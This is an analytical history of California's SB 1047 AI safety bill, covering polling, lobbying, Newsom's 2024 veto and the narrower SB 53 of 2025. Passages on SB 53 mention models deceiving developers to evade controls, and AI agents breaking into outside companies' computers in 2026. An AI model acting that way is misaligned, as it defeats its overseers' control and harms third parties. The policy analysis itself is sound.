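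An opponent of the bill had helped choose the opposing argument in the agreed text. In July, AIPI's respondents had read that opponents accused the bill's supporters of "fear mongering", which sounds more like an insult than a reason. The new text also mentioned the state board and the lawsuits, which a supporter might have preferred to leave out. The bill still led by 37 points, compared with 39 in July. AIPI's wording had evidently not created the majority, and the collaboration mostly added credibility.

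The question was still imperfect. Respondents read the supporters' case last, which may have helped it, although in July the opponents' case came last and the lead was about the same. The question also left out the $100 million minimum, and mentioning it might have reassured people worried about small companies.

The universities' poll is a useful check because neither side paid for it. In USC's *State poll* (2024), 56.9% supported the bill and 14.7% opposed it.

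Colson and Ball also asked which side people agreed with after reading more about the dispute, and here the majority shrank.

| What respondents had just read | For the bill | Against | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description and a short case for each side | 62% | 25% | 37 points |
| Fuller arguments from both sides | 54% | 28% | 26 points |
| Who was on each side, and why | 48% | 33% | 15 points |

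The last of these questions named Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton and the Los Angeles Times among the supporters, and Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, among the critics. 50% of Democrats sided with the supporters, 18 points below their support for the bill in the first question. Among Republicans, 47% sided with the supporters, only six points below their support in the first question. The comparison is loose, since agreeing with a group of people is different from supporting a bill, but it suggests that many Democrats' views were weak enough for a well-known Democrat to change.

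Whether Californians seemed to want their state to act also depended on how the question was worded. In AIPI's July poll, 57% wanted California to lead on regulating AI and 16% wanted it to avoid harsh rules. Colson and Ball asked whether California should take the lead if Congress remained inactive, or leave the subject to the federal government to avoid a confusing patchwork of laws. Respondents favoured California by 47% to 34%. Straight after his question on the bill, Rosenblatt asked only which level of government was best placed to make AI policy, and the federal government led by 51% to 25%. These answers conflict less than the press releases did, because someone can prefer a federal law and still want a state law while there is no federal one.

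### Support and salience

Even carefully worded questions can't measure an opinion that respondents didn't have before the interview, and none of the published results show how many had already heard of SB 1047. Rosenblatt found that 87% had recently heard "a lot" or "some" about AI, but that question was about AI in general.

Awareness of the bill was probably low. In *California Elections and Policy Poll*, Grose, Mendez Garcia and colleagues (2024) surveyed likely voters in January, within about a week after a debate between the candidates for a US Senate seat. Of those who answered, 52% did not know that the debate had happened. A bill in a state committee attracts far less attention than a Senate debate.

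Respondents to AIPI's July poll also seem to have been new to the subject. While 59% supported the bill, only 52% thought Newsom should sign it, and 47% thought their own representatives should vote for it, with 38% unsure. When asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, 60% chose "just right". The question had no option for people who did not know, so some of them probably chose the middle answer because they were unsure.

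Salience is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues. A bill can have wide support and almost no salience. The closest any of these polls came to measuring salience was a question in AIPI's July survey about how people would vote if their state representative supported the bill.

| Effect on their vote | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More likely to vote for the representative | 38% | 47% | 29% | 30% |
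| More likely to vote against | 16% | 11% | 15% | 25% |
| No difference | 47% | 42% | 56% | 45% |

Nearly half said that it would make no difference to their vote, and the true share was almost certainly higher, because people answered after a dozen questions about this one bill, with no mention of rents, crime or the candidate's party. Many of the Democrats who said it would make them more likely to support the candidate would have voted for a Democrat anyway.

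In the May poll, 86% called AI safety rules an important priority for California, but they were judging the issue by itself. Because respondents could call every issue important, the result doesn't show how they would rank AI safety against other issues. AIPI conceded in September that AI was less salient than other topics.

In the universities' poll, Proposition 36, a ballot measure to raise penalties for theft and drug offences, had 57.9% support, almost exactly the same as SB 1047. Christian Grose, one of the researchers, said that voters worried about crime were also more likely to support the challenger for Los Angeles district attorney, who led the incumbent by 24 points. None of the pollsters reported a similar link between concern about AI and support for a candidate.

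### What a governor could learn, and what it would have cost

By mid-September, Newsom could be confident that signing the bill would not be unpopular. In AIPI's July poll, even Republicans preferred a signature to a veto, by 38% to 28%. He could be almost as confident that a veto would lose him few votes, and he could not run for governor again. He had already vetoed a bill with a similar lead, a plan for an independent redistricting commission in Los Angeles. A few months after that veto, Grose and colleagues found 46% in favour of the plan and 13% against.

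AIPI warned in August that voters would blame Newsom for an AI-enabled catastrophe if he vetoed the bill. That warning depended on a disaster that had not happened, and the public alarm of 2026 was still far off. Opponents could also dismiss the favourable polls because sympathetic groups had commissioned them. The universities' result was the hardest to dismiss on those grounds, but it came out on 30 September, the day after the veto.

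The polls were more useful as a guide to what a bill should contain. Voters liked duties on companies better than new public institutions. In July, AIPI found over 70% support for compulsory safety measures and for a shutdown capability, but only 53% wanted the Frontier Model Division and 54% a public computing platform, with about a third unsure about each. Economic Security Project Action, which had contributed the bill's provision for a public computing centre, reported a similar pattern in the September YouGov poll. When respondents learned that the bill would also create the centre, the share who wanted Newsom to sign it fell from 80% to 72%. Among Republicans, it fell from 71% to 59%.

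Pollsters could have learned most of this at little cost before Wiener introduced the bill. AIPI and Encode Justice's October 2023 survey of Californians took two days. Grose and colleagues interviewed 1,416 likely voters, partly about pending state legislation, and finished nine days before the bill appeared. Their summary of findings includes nothing on AI. The YouGov poll was an omnibus, a survey on which several clients buy questions. The sponsors did not publish what they paid. As a rough guide, a few questions on an omnibus cost thousands of dollars, and a separate online poll of 1,000 people in one state costs tens of thousands.

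For that money, a strategist could have randomly given half the sample the supporters' description and the other half the opponents'. With 500 people in each half, any difference above about six points would be more than sampling error. The gap between AIPI's August poll and the Chamber's was 37 points. The pollster could also have asked people to rank AI against housing, crime and the cost of living, and told some respondents that leading Democrats opposed the plan, months before Pelosi publicly opposed it.

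## The governor's veto, September 2024

Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto SB 1047. Supporters and opponents had begun writing to him in early August, while the bill was still in the Assembly.

### Members of Congress ask for a veto

In a 7 August letter to Wiener, published by House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren said she had not expected the bill to move quickly. Eight days later, as the Assembly Appropriations Committee released the bill, she and seven other California House Democrats urged Newsom to veto it. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) lists the others as Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Lou Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters. Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna represented parts of Silicon Valley. The group admitted that it was "somewhat unusual" for them to comment on state legislation, according to Government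 Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*.

They argued that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy", so the bill relied on standards that did not yet exist. They also thought it focused on extreme and hypothetical dangers while largely ignoring deepfakes and disinformation, which were already doing harm. They believed the bill would put California's economy at risk "with very little public safety benefit".

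After the August amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Assembly Speaker, Robert Rivas. They supported the whistleblower protections, the public reporting and CalCompute, but still wanted the Assembly to reject the bill. They preferred to prevent chemical and biological attacks through federal controls on the physical tools needed to make the weapons, though such controls would not address cyberattacks, the bill's other main concern. They added that Californians could download a dangerous model published in another state. Lofgren also contacted state lawmakers personally before a key vote, according to *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024).

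On 16 August, Pelosi called the bill "more harmful than helpful" in *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047* (Pelosi, 2024). Much of the statement described Congress's own work on AI. She did not analyse the bill's provisions, and for objections she mostly relied on Lofgren, the eight members' letter and Li's article. The statement mattered because she was close to Newsom and her standing made it easier for other Democrats to oppose a bill that most of their colleagues in Sacramento supported.

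Encode Justice answered for the sponsors in *Setting the Record Straight*. Gandhi pointed out that the leading companies had already promised the White House to do this kind of testing. The House members had also claimed that the bill would hold developers to federal testing guidance that did not exist. Gandhi replied that the bill did not require developers to follow the guidance, and that the federal standards agency had published some in July. He was right on the first point, since the final text only told developers to consider such guidance. His best argument was that members of Congress who wanted a federal rule could pass one, which would override California's.

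### Scientists, employees and actors

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig and Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote to Newsom and legislative leaders on 7 August. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and stressed that it did not require a licence.

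Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that on 9 September about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta issued a statement supporting the bill. They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for the companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. The signatories included Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, and the head of legal at Musk's xAI. Their statement contradicted the House Democrats' claim that the science was not ready. The signatories were a small share of the companies' staff, but they knew what the tests involved, and many were publicly disagreeing with a current or former employer.

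More than 125 actors, directors, musicians and other entertainment figures followed with a letter on 24 September urging Newsom to sign the bill. Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024) quotes them reminding him that "We voted for you". One of them, Mark Ruffalo, had supported him in the 2021 recall election. But a week before the letter, Newsom had signed bills giving performers more control over digital copies of their voices and likenesses. Hollywood already had what it most wanted from him that year, so the actors had less to bargain with.

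### Newsom's remarks and the betting odds

Newsom discussed the bill on 17 September at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce. He was on stage with Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, who is godfather to Newsom's oldest child. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024) reported that he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and that he called some of the other AI bills on his desk "more surgical". He was worried about a chilling effect "particularly in the open source community", according to the law firm Covington & Burling.

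Newsom also said that he had not decided. Backstage, he had listened to two leaders in the field argue for and against signing. He told a reporter that it was a rare kind of bill, on which the decision depended on "who the last person on the call was" (Los Angeles Times, *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*, 2024).

A Polymarket contract paid one dollar if the bill became law by 30 September, so its price in cents was roughly the percentage chance traders gave the bill. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who supported the bill, noted on his blog, thezvi, that this chance fell from 46% to 20% on the day of the Dreamforce remarks. The odds fell from 0.85 to 0.25, which means traders treated the remarks as about 3.4 times as likely to come from a governor who would veto the bill as from one who would let it become law.

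A few days later, users of Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, gave a 77% chance that Newsom would veto the bill, a 17% chance that he would sign it, and a 6% chance that he would let it become law unsigned (*Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?*). The two markets agreed closely, although neither was large. Struct's *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill?* records 519 traders and a volume of $554,000 on the Polymarket contract.

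Dean Ball said afterwards that anyone paying attention could see the veto coming after Dreamforce. Before Dreamforce, bettors gave Newsom a roughly even chance of signing the bill. His record alone would have supported a 55% to 75% chance the previous winter, so the summer's opposition had probably lowered expectations, but not enough to make the campaign look hopeless.

### Size and cost as measures of risk

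Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected mainly to its thresholds. In his veto message, he wrote that the key question was whether to regulate models by their cost and the computing power used to train them, or to "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors".

SB 1047 first used thresholds to determine which developers had to investigate their models, then required those developers to assess the actual risk. A developer that spent $200 million on a model and found no unreasonable risk of critical harm could have released it. Supporters had a practical reason for starting with cost, because a company knows roughly what it will spend before it trains a model but can test the model's abilities only once the model exists. The thresholds also exempted small companies, as the bill's opponents had demanded all summer.

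The best defence of Newsom's view is that a fixed dollar figure becomes a worse measure of danger over time. Suppose the cost of training a model with given abilities halves every year. In two years, a developer could match today's $400 million model for $100 million, and after that, equally capable models would fall outside the bill. Developers can speed this up through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ashwinee Panda, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought Newsom "remarkably prescient" for this reason.

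Newsom also warned that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He gave no example, but models trained mainly on biological sequences are a good one. Biden's executive order set a lower threshold for them, of 10^23 operations. At 10^18 operations per dollar, training a model of that size costs about $100,000. SB 1047 had no lower threshold for biology, so a model designed to help engineer viruses could have fallen outside the bill.

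The bill's exemption of small models was a real gap that a short amendment could have closed, but it is a poor reason to leave the largest models unregulated as well. Astral Codex Ten doubts that anyone sincerely opposed the bill for sparing small models, since opponents had complained that it might cover too many of them. Twelve days before the veto, Newsom had worried about open-source developers. Within an hour of the veto, Pelosi praised him for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", who would have more to fear from a law that applied regardless of model size.

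Two commenters on another Manifold question, *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?*, explained how the veto message could be consistent. In their reading, Newsom wanted the law to cover models of more sizes but in fewer uses. Such a law would apply to a small model that runs part of a power grid but not to a large one that answers customers' questions about deliveries.

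There is some evidence that Newsom meant it. He had just signed AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. Its author was Jacqui Irwin, one of the seven Assembly Democrats who voted against SB 1047. The law has no compute threshold, and Mowshowitz noted that it applies even to people who give models away, so Newsom was evidently willing to regulate small developers, at least when compliance cost little.

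### Where a system is used

Newsom objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wrote that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them.

Newsom was right that the bill's duties applied to the model and not to its use. But the bill set no standards for functions such as summarising a document or answering a customer. A developer had to assess the whole model for critical harm before releasing it, and customers could then use it for ordinary work without anyone's permission. Mowshowitz overstates the point when he says the developer was "in the clear" after release, because it still had to undergo annual audits, report incidents and be able to shut the model down.

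Regulating AI by how it is used is a weak defense against deliberate misuse, because someone who wants help making a pathogen can use an ordinary chatbot at home, which is not a high-risk environment by any normal definition. Astral Codex Ten gives the hypothetical example of Meta releasing a model that al-Qaeda then fine-tunes for terrorism. A rule for users would work only if the terrorists obeyed it, and the developer is the only law-abiding party that could act beforehand.

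Newsom's approach makes more sense for accidents. If a utility lets an AI system control its equipment, the danger depends heavily on what the system can switch off and whether an engineer can override it. The utility knows these things, but the developer usually doesn't. The same model might be harmless in a call centre. A state could reasonably want rules for the utility whether or not it also regulates the developer. Gandhi had told the House Democrats that SB 1047 should not be the only AI law.

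Regulating by use could also be more burdensome than SB 1047. Ball, who had opposed the bill, warned that companies might have to document every use of AI, as companies seeking state contracts already did under one of Newsom's orders. Such rules would apply to thousands of businesses that will never train a model.

### False security and missing evidence

Newsom wrote that regulating only the largest models could give people "a false sense of security". This can happen when a company publishes an audit and files a signed statement of compliance. People may think the state has vouched for the product, when the company itself judged the risk. They might then see less need for further rules.

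However, Newsom offered no evidence that the bill would give people a false sense of security, and the same worry applies to any law that addresses only part of a problem. The veto announcement, Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), celebrated 17 AI bills he had signed that month, though it lists 18. They dealt separately with deepfakes, watermarks, health insurance and other subjects, and he did not suggest that any of them would make the public feel falsely secure.

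His last objection was that the bill lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning evidence about what AI can do and how fast that is changing. This resembled the House Democrats' argument that the science was immature. Supporters could answer that the bill's tests, records and audits would have produced such evidence. Without a law, the companies could decide how much of it to show the state.

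Still, a year of study before legislating could have given the Legislature a better idea of what to require. The bill would have asked courts to judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care when experts disagreed about which tests were any good. A company might have run every test then available and remained unsure whether it had complied. But Newsom did not say what finding would satisfy him, so a supporter could not tell whether he wanted better evidence or more time.

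On the day of the veto, Newsom signed SB 896, which required the state's emergency services office to analyse AI threats to critical infrastructure, including ones that could cause mass casualties. He also asked Li, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, to help develop guardrails, which led to an expert report in 2025. Teri Olle of Economic Security California found it ironic that he gave this job to people who had opposed the bill. Of the three, only Li had prominently opposed it, and she replied that safeguards needed the advice of people who build AI.

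### What Newsom conceded

In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. He wanted precautions in place and "clear and enforceable" consequences for bad actors. These statements did not support the position of companies that had argued for punishing only actual harm.

Newsom also rejected the argument that California should leave the subject to the federal government, which had been OpenAI's central objection and one of Lofgren's. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, and he disagreed with people who said the state had no role in risks to national security. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI* (2024), Lofgren thanked him but repeated that the federal government should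 handle the issue.

Newsom's veto message leaves out several of the campaign's favourite claims. It does not mention prison, the kill switch or open-source software, although he had raised open source at Dreamforce. Two days before the veto, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) had warned him about false accounts of the perjury clause, the kill switch and which developers the bill covered. He or his staff may have found the omitted claims wrong, out of date or not worth defending in an official document.

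Newsom softened his veto by endorsing the need for compulsory precautions and state action. Politicians often soften a refusal this way, and it did him little harm at the time, but advocates could now quote him when they returned with another bill. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark cited Newsom's position almost at once, welcoming his agreement with the company that rules were needed and promising to look for a consensus the following year.

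### Rival explanations of the veto

Few of the bill's supporters believed that Newsom's veto message gave his real reasons. They and others proposed alternative explanations, but most of these would also account for a veto, so the veto alone is not enough to determine which is right. The explanations differ in what else Newsom would be likely to do if they were true.

| If this decided the veto | One would expect Newsom to | Evidence |
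|---|---|---|
| His stated reasons | Seek wider coverage, or rules on use | His message and the other bills he signed |
| Donors and allies | Protect them in other disputes too | Public donations, but mostly second-hand reports of pressure |
| The state's economy | Accept rules that cost the industry little | His own remarks and earlier vetoes |
| National ambition | Follow whoever could most help or hurt a presidential campaign | Outsiders' inferences |
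| Caution under uncertainty | Postpone, study and reconsider | His remarks and the 2022 crypto veto |

**Stated reasons.** If Newsom had mainly wanted the bill to cover small models, he could have asked for that while it was still in the Legislature. Wiener said the governor's office never engaged with his office, according to KQED's *California Blinks*. The day before the SB 1047 veto, Newsom rejected a second bill on self-driving trucks and wrote that he had offered its author several amendments. He made no such claim about SB 1047, which gives Wiener's account more weight, though it is only one side's. Newsom's stated preference for regulating AI by use is easier to believe, since it matches most of the AI bills he signed.

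**Donors and allies.** Ron Conway, an early investor in technology companies and a major Democratic donor, was among more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who each gave over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the recall. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* lists Conway among the investors who fought the bill and says opponents hired lobbying firms with ties to the governor. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* names Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant, as one of Andreessen Horowitz's lobbyists.

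There is much less evidence of what these people did. An opinion piece in Transformer says, without naming a source, that Conway "reportedly lobbied hard" and seemed to threaten Wiener's career. Astral Codex Ten, citing anonymous supporters of the bill, writes that Conway "apparently" lobbied against it. Neither describes a conversation between Conway and Newsom. Conway had also supported Wiener in the past. Reid Hoffman, another big donor, praised the veto after the decision, but that does not show that he persuaded Newsom.

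That same month, Newsom also signed SB 976, which limits addictive social media feeds for children, over the objections of trade groups that represent Meta and Google. His signature suggests that donations did not buy the industry general protection from regulation, though they might still have bought attention on an issue that donors cared about more.

**The state's economy.** Newsom gave this reason himself at Dreamforce, saying, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." He began his veto message by noting that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Two people outside the governor's office also pointed to the economy. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, thought he was unlikely to sign a bill against the industry responsible for the largest swings in the state's income tax revenue. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, which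 opposed the bill, had told Pluribus News that the governor regarded technology as the economy's "crown jewel".

Newsom's choices fit this explanation well. The bills he signed on deepfakes and children's feeds mostly didn't regulate how AI models are built, whereas SB 1047 and the two truck bills would have restricted how companies developed or used a new technology. He never published an estimate of what SB 1047 would cost the state.

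Mowshowitz argues that the law's cost would have been small, because the share prices of Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Meta barely moved on 17 September or on the Monday after the veto. These price movements can only rule out a large effect. If the law would have cut Nvidia's value by 5%, a fall of 26 percentage points in the bill's chance of becoming law should have raised the share price by about 1.3%. For a 1% cut, the rise would have been about 0.26%, too small to notice among ordinary daily movements. The share prices also do not cover start-ups, and a governor can act on a fear that investors do not have.

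**National ambition.** Catie Stewart, a consultant who used to work for Wiener, said that anyone considering a presidential run in the next four to eight years would find it "a scary thing" to anger so many technology donors. This is a reasonable guess about Newsom's incentives, but she had no direct knowledge of his thinking. The bill's popularity gave him a reason to sign it, though most voters who liked it didn't care enough to reward him for signing. Newsom vetoed the bill on a Sunday, during a San Francisco 49ers football game. Ball suspected he chose that time so that few people would notice, but the deadline was the next day and Newsom had vetoed the truck bill on Saturday, so the timing doesn't need that explanation.

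Some people thought Pelosi opposed the bill mainly to hurt Wiener, who hoped to succeed her in Congress and might face her daughter for the seat. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* says her intervention was "widely seen" as an attempt to undercut him, but doesn't say by whom. Pelosi told KQED that her opposition had "nothing to do with elections". Even if she had wanted to hurt Wiener, that would not show that Newsom did. If he had, we would expect him to reject a similar bill from Wiener but accept it from somebody else.

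Kousser, the political scientist, suggested to KQED that Newsom may have vetoed the bill out of caution. Few people in Sacramento could predict how it would affect the industry, and with so many experts and companies warning against it, a veto may have looked safer. A governor can sign a revised bill the next year, but he cannot easily bring back research that a company has moved elsewhere. Newsom had used similar reasoning when he vetoed the first cryptocurrency bill in 2022.

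Concern for the economy, combined with caution, explains the most about Newsom's veto and requires the fewest assumptions. It accounts for his remarks, his earlier vetoes, his willingness to sign narrower bills and his request for more study. Donors could also have pressed him with the same arguments, though he may have needed little pressure if he already agreed with them. The claim that he rejected the bill for being too weak has the least support, and he probably would not have signed a stricter bill for small developers.

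### Why the Legislature did not override him

An override needed 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. In August, the bill had received six fewer than it would need in the Assembly.

Supporters could have found those six votes without converting any opponents, by adding six of the nine Assembly Democrats who had no recorded vote on the bill to the original 48, for a total of 54. Two of the nine had missed the vote because they were ill, but most of the other seven had probably withheld their votes on purpose. Even if each of the nine had a 50% chance of voting yes, independent of the others, the chance of getting at least six would have been only about one in four, assuming none of the 48 changed their minds.

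Some of the legislators who voted for SB 1047 would surely not have voted to override the veto. Passing the bill in August had left the final decision to Newsom, while an override would have openly rebuked a governor of their own party who still had two years to sign or veto their bills. Any members who had voted for the bill because they expected him to veto it would have had good reason to withhold their votes.

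The calendar made an override even harder. The Legislature had finished its regular work at the end of August, and the deadline was 28 November. Members would have had to return to Sacramento during or just after an election campaign to break with long custom. Wiener did not make an override his next step. He called the veto a setback, said he was proud of the debate the bill had started, and suggested he would take up the issue again the following year.

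## The narrower law of 2025

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Wiener wrote both bills. Two of SB 1047's sponsors, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice (by then usually called Encode), also sponsored SB 53, and a newer group, the Secure AI Project, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Because the author and governor were the same, the two bills can be compared more closely than most, but much besides the text had changed in that year.

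### The report Newsom asked for

After the veto, Li, Chayes and Cuéllar led a working group that published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) states that it does not argue for or against any particular bill. The draft's reviewers included Bengio and Lessig, who had urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, and Stoica, who had warned that the bill would help Chinese developers overtake American ones.

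Newsom had said that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis. The report set a fairly generous standard for evidence, accepting modelling, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as well as harm that has already happened. It pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. This was awkward for the House Democrats who had dismissed SB 1047's concerns as hypothetical. The report also listed evidence that had appeared since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

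The case for transparency is that developers know much more about their models than anyone else does. Bommasani and colleagues cited a 2024 index that scored 14 large developers on what they disclosed. The average was 47% for risks, 31% for the steps taken to reduce them, and 15% for the effects of models once in use. Tobacco companies had shown the danger of letting an industry keep its research to itself. If developers had to publish their safety practices, journalists and academics could compare them and more easily notice a company that cut corners.

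The report argued that disclosure was not enough. Its motto was "trust but verify", and for verification it recommended independent testing of models by outsiders. Companies' terms of service often forbid such testing, so it proposed legal protection for researchers who do it in good faith.

It also recommended an incident reporting system, mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. Such a system can reveal harms that legislators did not anticipate. Bommasani and colleagues advised starting with a narrow definition of an incident, because broad definitions in other fields had produced so many trivial reports that the important ones were hard to find. They also acknowledged that companies often fail to report even when the law requires it, and that a state needs staff to read the reports.

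### The compute threshold survived

In his veto message, Newsom had attacked regulating models by their size and cost. The report was less critical of this approach. It described four things a threshold could measure: the company, the cost of training, the model's abilities, or its effects on the public. Abilities and effects are closer to the actual danger, but, as SB 1047's supporters had argued, nobody can measure them until the model exists, and experts disagree about how. The report concluded that training compute "should not be used alone" but could serve as an easy first filter. It also called generic company-level thresholds "generally undesirable", because a small company can build an influential model, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek had done.

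SB 53 combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in SB 1047. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The revenue threshold replaced SB 1047's minimum training cost of $100 million.

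The combination is easier to defend than it looks, because the report accepted revenue tests meant to protect start-ups, and protecting them was plainly one of Wiener's aims. But the combination does not address Newsom's complaint that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The Legislature acknowledged this gap in the law's opening findings, where it wrote that models from smaller companies may become dangerous and that more legislation "may be needed at that time". From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, though only the Legislature can adopt them.

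In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) did not mention size or cost. He credited the report with providing "a roadmap" and pointed to the absence of national safety standards. The threshold had therefore not been an absolute obstacle for him. He may have objected to it only when it triggered expensive duties, or it may never have mattered much to him.

### The two texts compared

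| Subject | SB 1047 as vetoed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to prevent | Mass casualties, or damage of at least $500 million | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care; do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Shutdown | Required for copies the developer controls | Not mentioned |
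| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None; the framework must describe any use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
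| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 differs most from SB 1047 on liability. SB 1047 set a standard of care that a court could have applied to a developer's conduct. Under SB 53, a company writes its own framework for catastrophic risk and breaks the law only if it fails to publish the framework, departs from it, misleads the public about it or fails to report an incident. A developer could write an undemanding framework and follow it. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that Wiener ended one message announcing the new text in July 2025 with "No liability". Victims of a disaster could still sue under ordinary negligence law, because SB 53 leaves duties under other laws in place.

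This is close to what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024. But Anthropic had also accepted that a company should be held responsible for a poor plan after a disaster, and SB 53 left that out.

SB 53's penalties are much smaller than SB 1047's. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, SB 1047 would have allowed up to $100 million for a first violation. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, about 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that can be fined. But SB 1047's large penalties would have applied only after harm or during an imminent threat, while the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalty over a missing document. SB 53's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A smaller company that trained a model above the threshold would also have to report incidents, but the clause sets no fine for failing to do so.

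SB 53 left out some of SB 1047's most disputed provisions. It has no rules for cloud companies, creates no board, and does not make developers responsible for derivative models. Someone who makes small changes to a downloaded model does not become a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much computing that person has used or intends to use. Most of the open-source movement's objections to SB 1047 therefore no longer applied.

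SB 53 also goes further than SB 1047 in one respect, by requiring large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A model can do harm inside a company long before the public can use it, for instance by evading the people supervising it. Developers must also report any incident outside testing in which a model deceives them to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt.

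### What the last amendments removed

The bill was stronger in July than in September. At its hearing on 16 July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added yearly audits, which would have started in 2030 to give an audit industry time to develop. The amended bill also required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but did not require them to have that ability.

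On 5 September, a week before the Assembly vote, Wiener's bill changed again. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the cuts and said they were meant "to address opposition concerns". The changes removed the audits, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, and the attorney general lost the power to update which developers the law covered. Companies would now send their assessments of internal use to the state confidentially instead of publishing them.

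The amendments also narrowed the definition of an incident. The July version counted any theft of a frontier model's weights. The final text counts a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury, and it limits loss of control in the same way. This is a strange rule for stolen weights, because the authorities should be warned before the thief uses them. The narrower definition also meant that the law barely applied to the events of 2026, when AI agents broke into outside companies' computers.

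Local reporters harshly criticized these changes. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, judged that the law had traded away safety and liability provisions. He later asked about the whistleblower section and Wiener could not recall key details of the late changes, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. "Illusion" is too strong, since safety staff did gain new rights, including an anonymous internal channel at large developers. But that section doesn't cover an engineer outside the safety team who discovers a danger. The engineer has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report illegal conduct, and a company can take a serious risk without breaking any law.

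### Votes and positions

The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 on 28 May, before the report was finished and before Wiener added the safety frameworks. At that point the bill dealt mainly with whistleblowers and CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster, so the unanimous vote is weak evidence of support for regulating frontier AI.

The Assembly passed the final version 59 to 7 on 12 September, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) reported a vote of 45 to 7 in a document printed that night, before the roll call was available. Members probably added the other 14 ayes after the roll closed, as happened with SB 1047. The Senate accepted the amendments 29 to 8 the next day, with three senators absent, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

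| Final vote | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 48–16 | 59–7 |
| Senate | 30–9 | 29–8 |

The milder bill won 11 more votes in the Assembly than SB 1047 had. Jacqui Irwin, who had voted against SB 1047, voted for SB 53, as did Diane Dixon, a Republican. The Senate vote was almost the same as for SB 1047. At least five of the eight senators who voted no in September had voted aye in May, since only three had missed that vote. If senators had opposed SB 1047 mainly because of its penalties and standard of care, a bill without those provisions should have won more Senate votes.

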